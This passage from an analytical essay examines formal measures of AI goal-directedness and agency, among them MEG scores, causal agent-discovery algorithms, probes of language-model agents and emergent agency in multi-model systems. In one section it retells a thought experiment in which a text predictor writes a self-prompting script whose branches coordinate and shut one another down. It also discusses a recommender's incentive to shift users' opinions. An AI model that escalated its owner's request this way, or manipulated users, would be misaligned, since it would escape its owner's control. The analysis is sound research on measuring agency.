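| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The paper describes the known-utility score as falling when the task gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. But the score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 in the last step. The definition permits this because an optimal policy loses ln n from its score each time n moves are equally good, so the score depends on the ties along its route. A larger goal region may create more ties, but it may also change the route. Some of the rise could also be numerical error, since an optimal policy corresponds to an infinite β, which the algorithm can only approach.

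The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. The policy therefore fits the narrower goal of reaching only those squares, which is harder to achieve by accident. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This shouldn't happen if the network can represent the true reward, because the search could choose that reward and at least match the known-utility score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may not find the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

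The other experiment used policies that take a random move with probability ε and the best move otherwise.

| ε | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores correctly fall almost to 0 as the moves become random. However, the known-utility score is already down to 2.4 at ε = 0.1, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy with the smallest goal region. If the goal region was the same, making one move in ten at random lowered the score by over 90%. This is probably because of the cliff. MEG models a competent agent as making fewer mistakes where they lose more utility, but these policies move at random just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. So a system can score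 low because its mistakes don't fit the model, and an analyst who looked only at the true reward could miss a system that nearly always heads for its goal.

### What a score leaves out

The score depends heavily on the chosen variables. If a system is strongly directed at something nobody measured, its score will be misleadingly low. Recording a variable as yes or no rather than in fine detail can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a goal, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

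Including the system's own actions in the target creates the opposite danger. Suppose a language model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the target is the prompt and the reply. The model is the only optimal policy for a utility function that assigns 1 to the replies it gives and 0 to all others, so it gets the maximum score. A program that prints the letter "a" forever gets the maximum score for the same reason. If a model chooses its replies at random, the logarithm of each reply's probability can be used as that reply's utility. With β = 1, this utility function reproduces the model exactly, and the score becomes the upper bound minus the entropy of the replies. Scoring a language model on its own text therefore measures only how predictable the text is. For the photo sorter, a better target would be the state of the folders, without the commands.

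MEG also measures behaviour only in the situations a system actually meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. A system may also appear to pursue one goal when it is pursuing another that usually accompanies it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour after interventions, as causal discovery does, might distinguish the two goals, but they leave this for future work.

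To calculate the score, the analyst has to run other policies in the same environment and see how well they would have done, so logs of past behaviour aren't enough. For a composite that includes a person, this may mean asking her to respond to messages from policies that nobody would use. Even with a simulator, the calculation may need too much computing power when there are many variables. The published experiments ran on a laptop and give little evidence of how it would scale.

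### Whether the score measures anything objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and they raise several objections to MEG. In one, they imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. But MEG gives every such mouse a score of 0. They acknowledge this and reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means that none of the behaviours is goal-directed towards cheese.

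Rajcic and Søgaard's black-hole example is harder to dismiss. A mouse can go left or right, but it ends up in the black hole either way. Its decision affects its path, so the theorem about things a system can't affect may not apply, and Rajcic and Søgaard say the verdict depends on how one formalises the example. If the target is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy earns the same utility. The maximum-entropy set then contains only the random policy, and every mouse scores 0. If the target also includes the path, a mouse that always goes left can score 0.693, but that score reflects a preference for going left, and the goal of reaching the hole still scores 0. The remaining objection is that one has to choose the variables, which MacDermott and colleagues already accept.

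The objection about granularity is more serious. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether cream cheese would do, and whether being granted legal rights to the cheese would satisfy it. MEG can compare such goals when they predict different behaviour, but adding detail to the target can never lower the score and may raise it, because any utility function over "cheese or no cheese" is also a utility function over "which cheese, if any".

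The lopsided mouse shows how this can mislead. Its score for cheese is 0.193, but the score can rise to nearly 0.36 if the target also includes the side the cheese is on. The higher score uses a utility function that values cheese on the left far more than cheese on the right, but the mouse may like all cheese equally and have a poor sense of smell on one side. In CliffWorld, the same bias towards detail made a policy trained for four goal squares look more like one trained for only the nearest. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of penalising complicated utility functions, which would reduce the problem but require choosing a penalty.

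In the last example, two mice each smell the cheese, observe what the other decides, and move simultaneously. Each decision then causes the other, which creates a loop in the causal graph, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the problem is computationally intractable. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and each mouse may have to reason about what the other thinks it will do.

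The example is impossible if taken literally, though, because neither mouse can respond to a move the other hasn't made yet. If they take turns, or respond to each other's previous move, each move can have its own variable and the loop disappears. To score one mouse, the analyst can hold the other's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment, so she doesn't have to solve a game.

This still has drawbacks. If each mouse has two options and remembers everything, there are over a million possible histories after ten rounds. A fixed policy may also be a poor approximation if the second mouse would change its habits once the first began to bluff. MEG would then compare the first mouse with alternatives that would have scored differently in reality than in the calculation. The fixed-policy assumption is safer for a language model working with software that doesn't learn during the task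 than for one working with a person who does.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many agents, looking for features such as persistence without first defining the goal. Simulations would help with the problem of limited situations, but an observer who measures persistence still has to describe what the system is persisting in.

### Measures that allow for ability and belief

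The lopsided mouse could lack either the desire or the ability to get cheese on the right. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, it estimates an agent's capabilities in controlled tasks, works out the best the agent could do with those capabilities, and compares its actual behaviour with that. A poor sense of smell on one side would then no longer lower the mouse's score.

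Other newer measures use graded levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law about intent. A system gets level 0 for purpose if it is purely reactive and has no representation of a goal, level 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and level 2 if it keeps to the goal within a single context. These levels can conflict with MEG scores. AlphaGo's policy network reacts to one position at a time, so it might get level 0, but it would get a high MEG score if its moves were close enough to the best ones.

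*Mechanistic* measures are based on a system's internals instead. Most use *probes*, small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. Xu and Rivera trained a probe to distinguish language models trained with sparse feedback from those trained with dense feedback. It placed models trained on ten tokens per sequence between models trained on one token and models trained on all of them, as one would expect if it had learned something about how sparse the feedback was.

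Their tests in a simulated taxi, where the classifier was given the policies themselves, were less encouraging. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to collect and deliver a passenger and altered 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the goal-directedness ratings hardly changed. When they altered actions so that the taxi stayed put less often, the ratings rose above those of the trained policies. The classifier had probably learned to detect movement. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to tell what such a classifier measures without agreed examples of goal-directed systems.

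Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any probe could succeed, since different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This shows that it is hard to read goals from weights across many separately trained networks, which can compute the same thing with quite different weights. Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier instead read activity in copies of a single model, which is a much easier problem.

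They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. A probe would then detect "yellow", and identifying the mouse's goal would require knowing what is yellow in its surroundings.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine both approaches. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, walk through text mazes to a goal square. Its moves got worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without a door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were steps towards the key. The researchers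 suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A score for reaching the goal square would count these steps only as errors, although many of them were directed at the key.

The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But two of the four directions are often equally good in an open maze, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right in a slightly different maze. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one in most conditions. Arghal and colleagues attribute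 this to their reducing an imprecise map to a single position each for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, but it also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about it, compared with 42% before and 25% by chance. It got the next five moves all correct at most 7% of the time, still far above the chance rate of 0.1%. So the model's activity contains some information about upcoming moves, and possibly a rough plan. It is less clear that the model uses the map that can be read from its activity. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in a single layer, at the positions where the map had been read, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the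 maze or just before the answer.

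## Finding agents in a causal graph when decisions are spread out

The third formal measure also relies on interventions, but these change the world around a system rather than the activity inside it. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

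Suppose someone converts a heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same is true of most learned policies that are no longer updated. AlphaGo's policy network would keep surrounding territory even if the rules changed so that the smaller territory won. The network therefore isn't an agent, even if it has a high MEG score, but the network together with its training process is. Anyone drawing a system's boundary therefore has to specify how far back in time the system extends, as well as which components it includes.

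### Rules as variables

Testing whether a policy would change requires a graph in which the policy is itself a variable. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and can't see the cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Because the floor is icy, the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the opposite side otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, compared with 30% if it heads left.

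The graph has three ordinary, or *object-level*, variables: the mouse's choice (D), its new position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). Each has a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that sets its value. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, call these rules the mouse's policy, the iciness and the cheese distribution. A graph that includes mechanism variables is a *mechanised causal graph*.

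Most causal models assume that these rules don't affect one another. The physical law that relates altitude to temperature, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. A policy is an exception. If the cheese starts appearing on the left 90% of the time, heading left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns of the change will switch. The mouse will also switch if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The graph therefore has arrows from both the iciness and the cheese distribution to the policy.

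An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. If she puts the mouse on the left in a single trial, she changes its position but gives it no chance to adapt. To intervene on a rule, she has to change it in every trial, wait for the mouse's habits to settle, and then measure its policy over many more trials.

### From experiments to a labelled graph

The first algorithm finds the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, it holds everything else fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second responds. The mouse graph has six variables, so it has 30 such pairs. In a comment on a post about Kenton and colleagues' paper, one of the researchers estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This seems optimistic, because ruling out an arrow can require repeating the test for every combination of values the other variables might take.

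The algorithm then labels some of the arrows between rules as *terminal*, meaning they start at something the system wants for its own sake. The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy is terminal because it passes two tests. The policy still responds to the cheese distribution when getting the cheese has no further effects, and it stops responding when the mouse's choice has no effects. The arrow from the iciness fails the first test because the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is.

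The second test excludes things that change for no purpose, such as a wooden door, which would swell in a damp climate whether or not anyone needed to open it.

A second algorithm turns the result into a *game graph*, which shows decisions, utilities and the agents they belong to. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its rule, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts at its rule. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and all remaining variables are chance variables. If no rule responds to any other, the graph contains no agents.

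Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally given what they know, which real mice don't. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the result also covers only whether an agent responds, not how much. A mouse that went from heading right 80% of the time to 79% would count the same as one that switched completely.

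### Telling an agent from a lucky device

Kenton and colleagues claim that their method handles accidental success better than agents-versus-devices classification, which considers only what a system actually does. We can check this with the cart that always reached the blue target. Suppose one cart is steered by a planner whose goal is to reach blue, and another by a sensor wired to turn the wheel towards the blue side. After eight trials, both carts have the same record and the same P(agent) of 0.74.

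The experimenter reverses the steering, so that turning the wheel left sends the cart right, and gives both carts a chance to learn about the change. The planner turns the wheel the other way and still reaches blue. The wired cart turns the wheel as before and reaches red every time, so only the planner is an agent under the causal definition.

However, an observer could also put these results into the Bayesian calculation. After eight trials with the reversed steering, P(agent) is above 0.999 for the planner and about 0.0004 for the wired cart, if the device hypothesis takes account only of which side is blue. Most of the advantage therefore comes from running the experiment rather than from how one analyses it. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' method, though, the causal definition requires such an experiment.

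### An actor and its critic

*Actor-critic learning* is a common design that splits a decision between two components. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action using those estimates. Kenton and colleagues model one step of this process with six variables. The critic sets Q, a list with one estimate for each action. The actor's action, A, affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R. Y is the critic's estimate for the action taken. W measures how accurate that estimate was and equals −(R − Y)², so it is at most 0. The actor chooses A to make Y high, and the critic sets Q to make W high.

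Suppose two actions have rewards of 3 and 5. After training, the critic's estimates are 3 and 5, and the actor takes the action worth 5. The experimenter then raises the lower reward to 6 and lets both components continue learning, with the actor trying each action often enough for the critic to learn the new reward. The critic raises its estimate to 6, and the actor switches actions. The actor appears to be responding to the reward.

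But the algorithm holds the critic's rule fixed when it tests whether the reward affects the actor directly. With the estimates stuck at 3 and 5, the actor keeps taking the same action whatever the reward, so there is no arrow from the reward's rule to the actor's. There are arrows from the reward's rule to the critic's and from the critic's rule to the actor's, but neither is terminal. The critic's rule stops responding to the reward's rule if the critic's score no longer depends on rewards, and the actor's rule stops responding to the critic's rule if Y no longer depends on Q.

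The terminal arrows run from Y's rule to the actor's rule and from W's rule to the critic's rule. If Y became the negative of the critic's estimate, the actor would switch to the action with the lowest estimate, even if nobody still scored the critic's accuracy. If W rewarded errors instead of penalising them, the critic would start giving bad estimates.

| Variable | Label | Agent |
|---|---|---|
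| Q, the critic's estimates | Decision | Critic |
| W, the accuracy of the estimate | Utility | Critic |
| A, the action | Decision | Actor |
| Y, the estimate for the action taken | Utility | Actor |
| S, the state | Chance | None |
| R, the reward | Chance | None |

The algorithm finds two agents because no terminal arrow links the actor's variables with the critic's. Neither agent has the reward as its utility, although together they learn to collect it.

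This matters for predicting what such a system will do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that one could reasonably draw the graph with the critic as the only agent. Neither the state nor the reward would then lie on the path from the critic's estimates to its score, so someone using the standard analysis would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence them. Kenton and colleagues reply that their algorithm avoids this mistake by identifying the actor's choice as a decision. But the standard analysis applies only to single agents, so the corrected graph doesn't show that the system is trying to influence the reward. Showing that would require a theory of the incentives two agents have jointly, which Kenton and colleagues leave to future work.

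Drawing the actor and the critic as one node solves the problem more simply. The graph then keeps only the action, the state and the reward, and leaves out Q, Y and W. With no separate critic to hold fixed, the rule for choosing actions changes when the experimenter changes the reward. The arrow representing this dependence is terminal because nothing in the graph comes after the reward. The algorithm now finds a single agent that chooses actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this kind of coarser graph as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

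In a comment on the post, Leventov modelled a textbook actor-critic system and concluded that it is best described as one agent, with the critic's estimates forming part of the rule for choosing actions. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) models the same system as two agents with the same utility variable, the difference between how an action turns out and what the critic expected. The actor tries to maximise this difference, while the critic tries to bring it to zero. Kenton and colleagues' rule would count them as one agent because they share a utility variable, even though they have different goals for it.

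One of the paper's authors, in a reply to another comment, expected a graph's level of detail to affect how many agents it contains, but not whether it contains any. This can't hold for a coarse graph that shows only the system's actions, because it contains nothing for those actions to be aimed at. It may hold for graphs that keep at least one of the system's goals.

### One objective, two sets of information

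Merging all decisions that share a utility is correct for a program that makes two moves in a row towards the same goal, but less suitable for a team. Kenton and colleagues consider an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. They acknowledge that the algorithm is wrong to assign all the human's and robot's decisions to one agent.

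Economists had studied such groups long before. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner described a team as a group whose members share one payoff but have different information and control different actions. The team's problem is to find the decision rules, one for each member, that together give the highest average payoff.

For example, suppose two models each watch a different server. Each server fails on half of all nights, independently of the other. The engineer should get exactly one phone call if at least one server has failed, and none otherwise. Neither model can see the other's server or whether the other has called.

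If each model calls when its own server fails, the pair is right on 75% of nights and wrong when both servers fail. No other pair of rules does better. For the pair to be right when nothing has failed, neither model can call while its own server is working. For it to be right when only one server has failed, each model must call when its own server is down. But then both call when both servers are down, which is the wrong response. Although the two models have exactly the same goal, they can't match a single agent that sees both servers, which would be right every night.

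Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called *sufficient recall* might separate agents that share a utility. An agent has sufficient recall if its decision rules don't depend on one another in a loop. The two models' rules do, because each model should call when its server fails if the other never calls, but should never call if the other always does. Under this condition, the models would count as two agents.

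Now suppose the scaffold records what the first model saw and did, and the second model reads this record before deciding. The second model then knows everything relevant, and the pair can be right every night. Its best choice no longer depends on the first model's rule, so the loop disappears and the pair can count as one agent. If the scaffold passes on only whether the first model called, the pair can still be right every night. But the second model has to know the first model's rule to know what it means when the first model didn't call, so the loop remains and the pair still counts as two agents.

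However, this condition can't distinguish a team from a forgetful individual. *Influence diagrams* represent decisions in the same way as game graphs, traditionally with the assumption that a decision-maker remembers everything it has seen and done. Without this assumption, the diagram for one model that checks both servers in turn, with no memory in between, is the same as the diagram for two models. We can likewise describe bridge partners as two players with the same goal, or as one player who holds two hands and forgets each while playing the other.

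The algorithm varies one decision rule while holding the other fixed. This isn't possible if both servers use the same model with the same instructions, because changing one rule also changes the other. An experimenter could get around this by giving the model different instructions for each server.

Spreading influence across components can also hide an agent completely. Suppose customers at a restaurant pay before they eat. The chef's cooking can't affect tonight's income, but a habit of cooking well brings in more customers. When the algorithm tests the chef's decision rule, it holds fixed the customers' rule for choosing where to eat. Cooking well then seems to bring the chef no benefit, so the algorithm classifies the cooking as a chance variable instead of a decision. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any agent that benefits only through how others adapt to it. A company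 that trains a helpful model to attract subscribers might be such an agent.

### Whether the agent is in the system or the drawing

MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal definition doesn't say what makes a variable a mechanism. Their example of a mouse that sees cheese and heads towards it can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that has them. MacDermott and colleagues consider the two drawings essentially the same causal model, and MEG gives both the same score. MacDermott and Everitt also co-wrote Kenton and colleagues' paper.

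The choice of object-level variables matters too. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. All three graphs are reasonable, but they differ in what counts as the designer's decision or utility.

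Mechanism variables reveal things an ordinary graph can hide. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than real clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to change users' opinions. But if its makers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and then the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues found this path by adding mechanism variables. Leventov replies that the user model is itself a mechanism, since it describes how the user behaves, yet the paper draws it as an ordinary variable. If so, even Kenton and colleagues find it hard to distinguish mechanism variables from ordinary ones.

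In response to a similar comment, one of the authors pointed to an appendix that derives the distinction between mechanisms and object-level variables from repetition. In its example, a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns from the payouts. The derivation starts with a graph of two rounds, in which the program's policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first. Removing the first choice and payout, but keeping their effects, leaves a direct arrow from the machines' odds to the second policy. Merging the two rounds' copies of each rule then gives the mechanised graph. The mechanisms are the rules that persist from round to round, and the object-level variables are what happens within a round.

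This works well for a slot machine or a laboratory mouse, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round. Leventov notes that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which blurs the distinction. Ånestrand treats a variable as a mechanism only if it eventually settles, so a learner that never settles counts as part of the environment. He also points out that a system with two learners may contain one agent or two, depending on which variables one treats as mechanisms. Finding every possible agent would therefore require trying every way of dividing up the variables.

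A commenter also asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The author hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or retrained, and said the method's main value is conceptual because nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment.

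Whether the photo sorter counts as an agent depends on the length of a round. Suppose someone swaps the commands for moving and copying files, and the model changes its commands after the computer's output reveals the swap. The model's weights stay the same. If a round is the whole job, the output is another input, the model's rule for choosing commands doesn't change, and the sorter isn't an agent. If a round is a single command, the conversation so far carries over from one round to the next. The rule then changes as the conversation grows, and the model together with its conversation is an agent. The experimenter chooses the round length, but anyone who makes the same choice can repeat the experiment and check the result.

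## When the whole scores as goal-directed and no part does

A composite can have a high MEG score while each of its components scores 0. Sometimes this is because the analyst scored the components while they were disconnected from everything they could affect. At other times the components are connected, but the rest of the composite would compensate if any one of them failed. Disconnection is the less interesting case, because reconnecting a component usually restores its score.

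### A text predictor before and after someone runs its output

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an online essay, imagines a language model trained mainly to predict text. The model has no wants and no memory between calls, and each call gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends two online shops. She asks for a better way, and it replies with a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code it returns.

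As printed, the script would soon fail, because the model's command for calling itself is a guess and a misspelt variable name loses every suggestion. But the owner could fix these mistakes and run it. In the essay's story, one call produces a proposal to improve the programs' poor coordination by telling later calls how much time is left. Other calls add error handling and a shared database, and the best-organised branch eventually shuts the others down. These changes are all in the programs around the model, which is no smarter than before.

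The model's score depends on whether someone runs the script it chooses. Suppose it always chooses the only script out of 1,000 that gets the paperclips, and the target is whether the paperclips arrive. The model scores 0 if nobody runs the script, because its choice can't affect the target. If the owner runs whatever script she receives, the model scores ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, for the same choice.

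But those 6.91 nats belong to the model, which is a component. Her decision to run the script also has a positive score, 0.693, because there would be no paperclips without it. Since both parts have positive scores once they are connected, this isn't a goal-directed whole made of undirected parts. It only looks like one if we compare a disconnected part with the connected whole. We don't need a theory of emergence to explain that difference, just as we don't need one to explain why an engine moves nothing until it is installed in a car.

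A model is also hard to disconnect completely when people read what it writes. In the essay's other ending, the owner decides not to run the script and instead follows the model's earlier advice to buy the paperclips online. That advice still has an effect because the owner acts on it, taking the place of the loop.

*Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* concludes that agents can arise from systems that aren't agents, because the best answer to a question may be a program that pursues a goal. This seems plausible, although the essay's story is only a thought experiment. A critical comment on its Alignment Forum page calls it clearly false that "agency is orthogonal to optimization power". MEG partly supports this comment, because a model that reliably finds the one effective script in 1,000 gets the highest possible score once someone runs its output. MEG doesn't measure inner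 states, so the model could get this score without wanting anything.

### Ten reviewers, when nine are enough

Redundant components can score 0 even when they are connected. Suppose a company releases a software fix if at least nine of its ten reviewers, all copies of a language model, approve it. They vote in turn and see the earlier votes, but each approves every fix regardless of those votes. The target is whether the company releases the fix.

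If the other nine reviewers' policies are held fixed, a fix gets nine approvals whatever the tenth does. No reviewer can affect the target alone, so each scores 0.

To score all ten together, the analyst marks every vote as a decision. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of votes, and 11 of them lead to a release: unanimous approval and the ten sequences with a single rejection. The maximum-entropy policy that always gets the fix released gives each of these sequences a probability of 1/11. Under this policy, the first reviewer approves with probability 10/11, the second approves with probability 9/10 if the first did, and so on down to 1/2 for the tenth. These probabilities multiply to 1/11. Ten coin flips would produce unanimous approval with probability 1/1,024, so the composite's score is

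ln(1/11) − ln(1/1,024) = ln(1,024/11) ≈ 4.53 nats.

Maximum-entropy policies with lower success rates give unanimous approval a lower probability, so none of them improves on this.

The boundary can also go around a group of m reviewers, with the rest fixed at approving. Then m + 1 of the 2ᵐ sequences lead to a release, and the score is ln(2ᵐ/(m + 1)).

| Reviewers inside the boundary | Score in nats |
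|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 4.53 |

Any two reviewers together have a positive score, because the fix fails if both reject it. Individual reviewers score zero because the fix can pass with one rejection. If the company required all ten approvals, each reviewer would score 0.693 and the composite would score 6.93, the sum of the reviewers' scores.

The composite's score also depends on whether the reviewers can see each other's votes. If they couldn't, at most one of them could vote at random without putting the release at risk, and the composite would score at least 9 × 0.693 = 6.24. Reviewers who see the earlier votes can reject a fix whenever nobody else has done so yet. This gives them more ways to succeed, so their unanimity is weaker evidence of a goal.

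A reviewer's individual score depends on how the others behave. Suppose the other nine flip coins, and the one being scored still always approves. If it can't see the other votes, approving raises the chance of a release from 1/512 to 10/512. The effect is small, but MEG doesn't depend on the scale of utilities, so the reviewer still scores the full 0.693.

If the reviewer does see the earlier votes, its score depends on its place in the order. Two rejections block a fix, and votes after that make no difference. The first and second reviewers always have some influence, and each scores 0.693. By the third vote, the fix is already blocked a quarter of the time, so the third reviewer scores 0.520. The tenth vote matters only if there has been exactly one rejection, which happens with probability 9/512, so the tenth reviewer scores 0.012. The reviewer approves every time in all these cases,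 but its score ranges from 0.012 to 0.693, and it would score 0 if the others always approved too.

### Causes that are not needed

Philosophers of causation call a similar problem *overdetermination*. Suppose two children throw stones that hit a window at the same instant, and each stone would have broken it alone. On a simple test of causation, a throw was a cause only if the window would not have broken without it. The window would still have broken if we removed just one throw, whichever one we chose, so by this test neither throw was a cause, even though nothing else hit the window.

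A common solution is to ask whether the outcome would have depended on the throw in slightly different circumstances, for example if the other stone had missed. An analyst can apply the same test to the reviewers by assuming that one of them always rejects. The other nine approvals are then all necessary, and each of those reviewers scores 0.693.

The solution works only if the analyst limits which circumstances count. If the analyst fixes two reviewers at rejecting, the others score 0 again. Without limits, the analyst could find circumstances in which almost anything makes a difference. A score for one component should therefore come with a statement of what the others were doing.

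The causal method of Kenton and colleagues already varies the circumstances, since it draws an arrow if there is a response under at least one setting of the other rules. In some of these settings, exactly one reviewer rejects. So if the reviewers adapt their votes to get fixes released, the method identifies all ten votes as decisions and assigns them to one agent, because they share a utility. If the reviewers approve everything regardless, it finds no agent among them. MEG scores each reviewer 0 in both cases, so a zero doesn't show that a redundant component has no goal.

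### Arguments for agency in the system

The examples so far concern scores. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, make a more general argument that a system can have agency its components lack. It has roughly four steps:

1. A system has *functional agency* to the extent that it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes.
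2. A language model has only a limited amount of functional agency. It can adapt to a conversation, but it knows about correlations between prompts and responses rather than about what its actions cause.
3. Tools, memory, and contact with the environment and other models can supply what the model lacks.
4. A system can therefore have a lot of functional agency even if not every component does.

The definition in the first step is adapted from the one Kenton and colleagues use. It concerns whether a system is free to choose how it carries out its task, so a composite can qualify as goal-directed even though a person gave it that task.

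The second step relies on studies of models' weaknesses, many from 2023 and 2024, and it becomes less convincing as models improve. If a model can already reason about the effects of its actions, interaction with other components explains less of what the system can do.

Most of the paper is about the third step and draws on mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience. Babies learn what "round" means by combining what they see and feel with the movements needed to trace a circle, and a model with several kinds of input might form better concepts in the same way. People learn about causes by making predictions and correcting their errors, which a model could do by running code and checking the result. People who share how confident they are can correct each other's judgement, and models that pass on their uncertainty might do the same.

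Miehling and colleagues present these reasonable suggestions as possibilities. They note that no agentic system was known to use explicit hierarchical predictive processing, the theory behind their account of causal learning, and that the gains are not automatic. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) likewise treats synergy as a structural property of how parts relate to the whole.

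"Not every component" in the conclusion is much weaker than "no component". A system with one very capable model surrounded by simple tools would satisfy the weaker claim. The components in the paper are language models with tools, and each already has some functional agency by the paper's standards. The argument therefore supports the claim that a whole can be more of an agent than its parts, but not that it can be an agent when none of its parts are.

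Miehling and colleagues also describe a pair of models in which one divides up a task and gives the other a subgoal. They say the pair has some autonomy over its goals, which neither model has alone. This seems a little overstated, because the first model chooses the subgoal as a means to a task that a person gave it. But no person chose the second model's goal directly, and the original request constrains each new subgoal less as the chain of delegation gets longer.

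Dennett's account of minds as made of simpler parts supports the stronger conclusion. He defended the account in *Brainstorms* (1978) and recalled it in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. Dennett calls these *homunculi*, or little people, because the programmer describes each one by its task, as one might describe a member of a committee. The programmer then divides each task into simpler ones. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* describes the parts as getting progressively "stupider", until the ones at the bottom aren't intelligent at all. A part that only compares two numbers doesn't need a goal. If every division works, the whole system pursues a goal even though it consists entirely of parts without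 one.

However, this conclusion applies only to the smallest parts. The evaluators and overseers are one level below the whole, and the programmer describes them as having tasks of their own. A chess program has no goal-directed parts if we divide it into single instructions, but it may have some if we divide it into a move generator, an evaluator and a search procedure. So the claim that no part is goal-directed is incomplete until we say how finely we divide the system.

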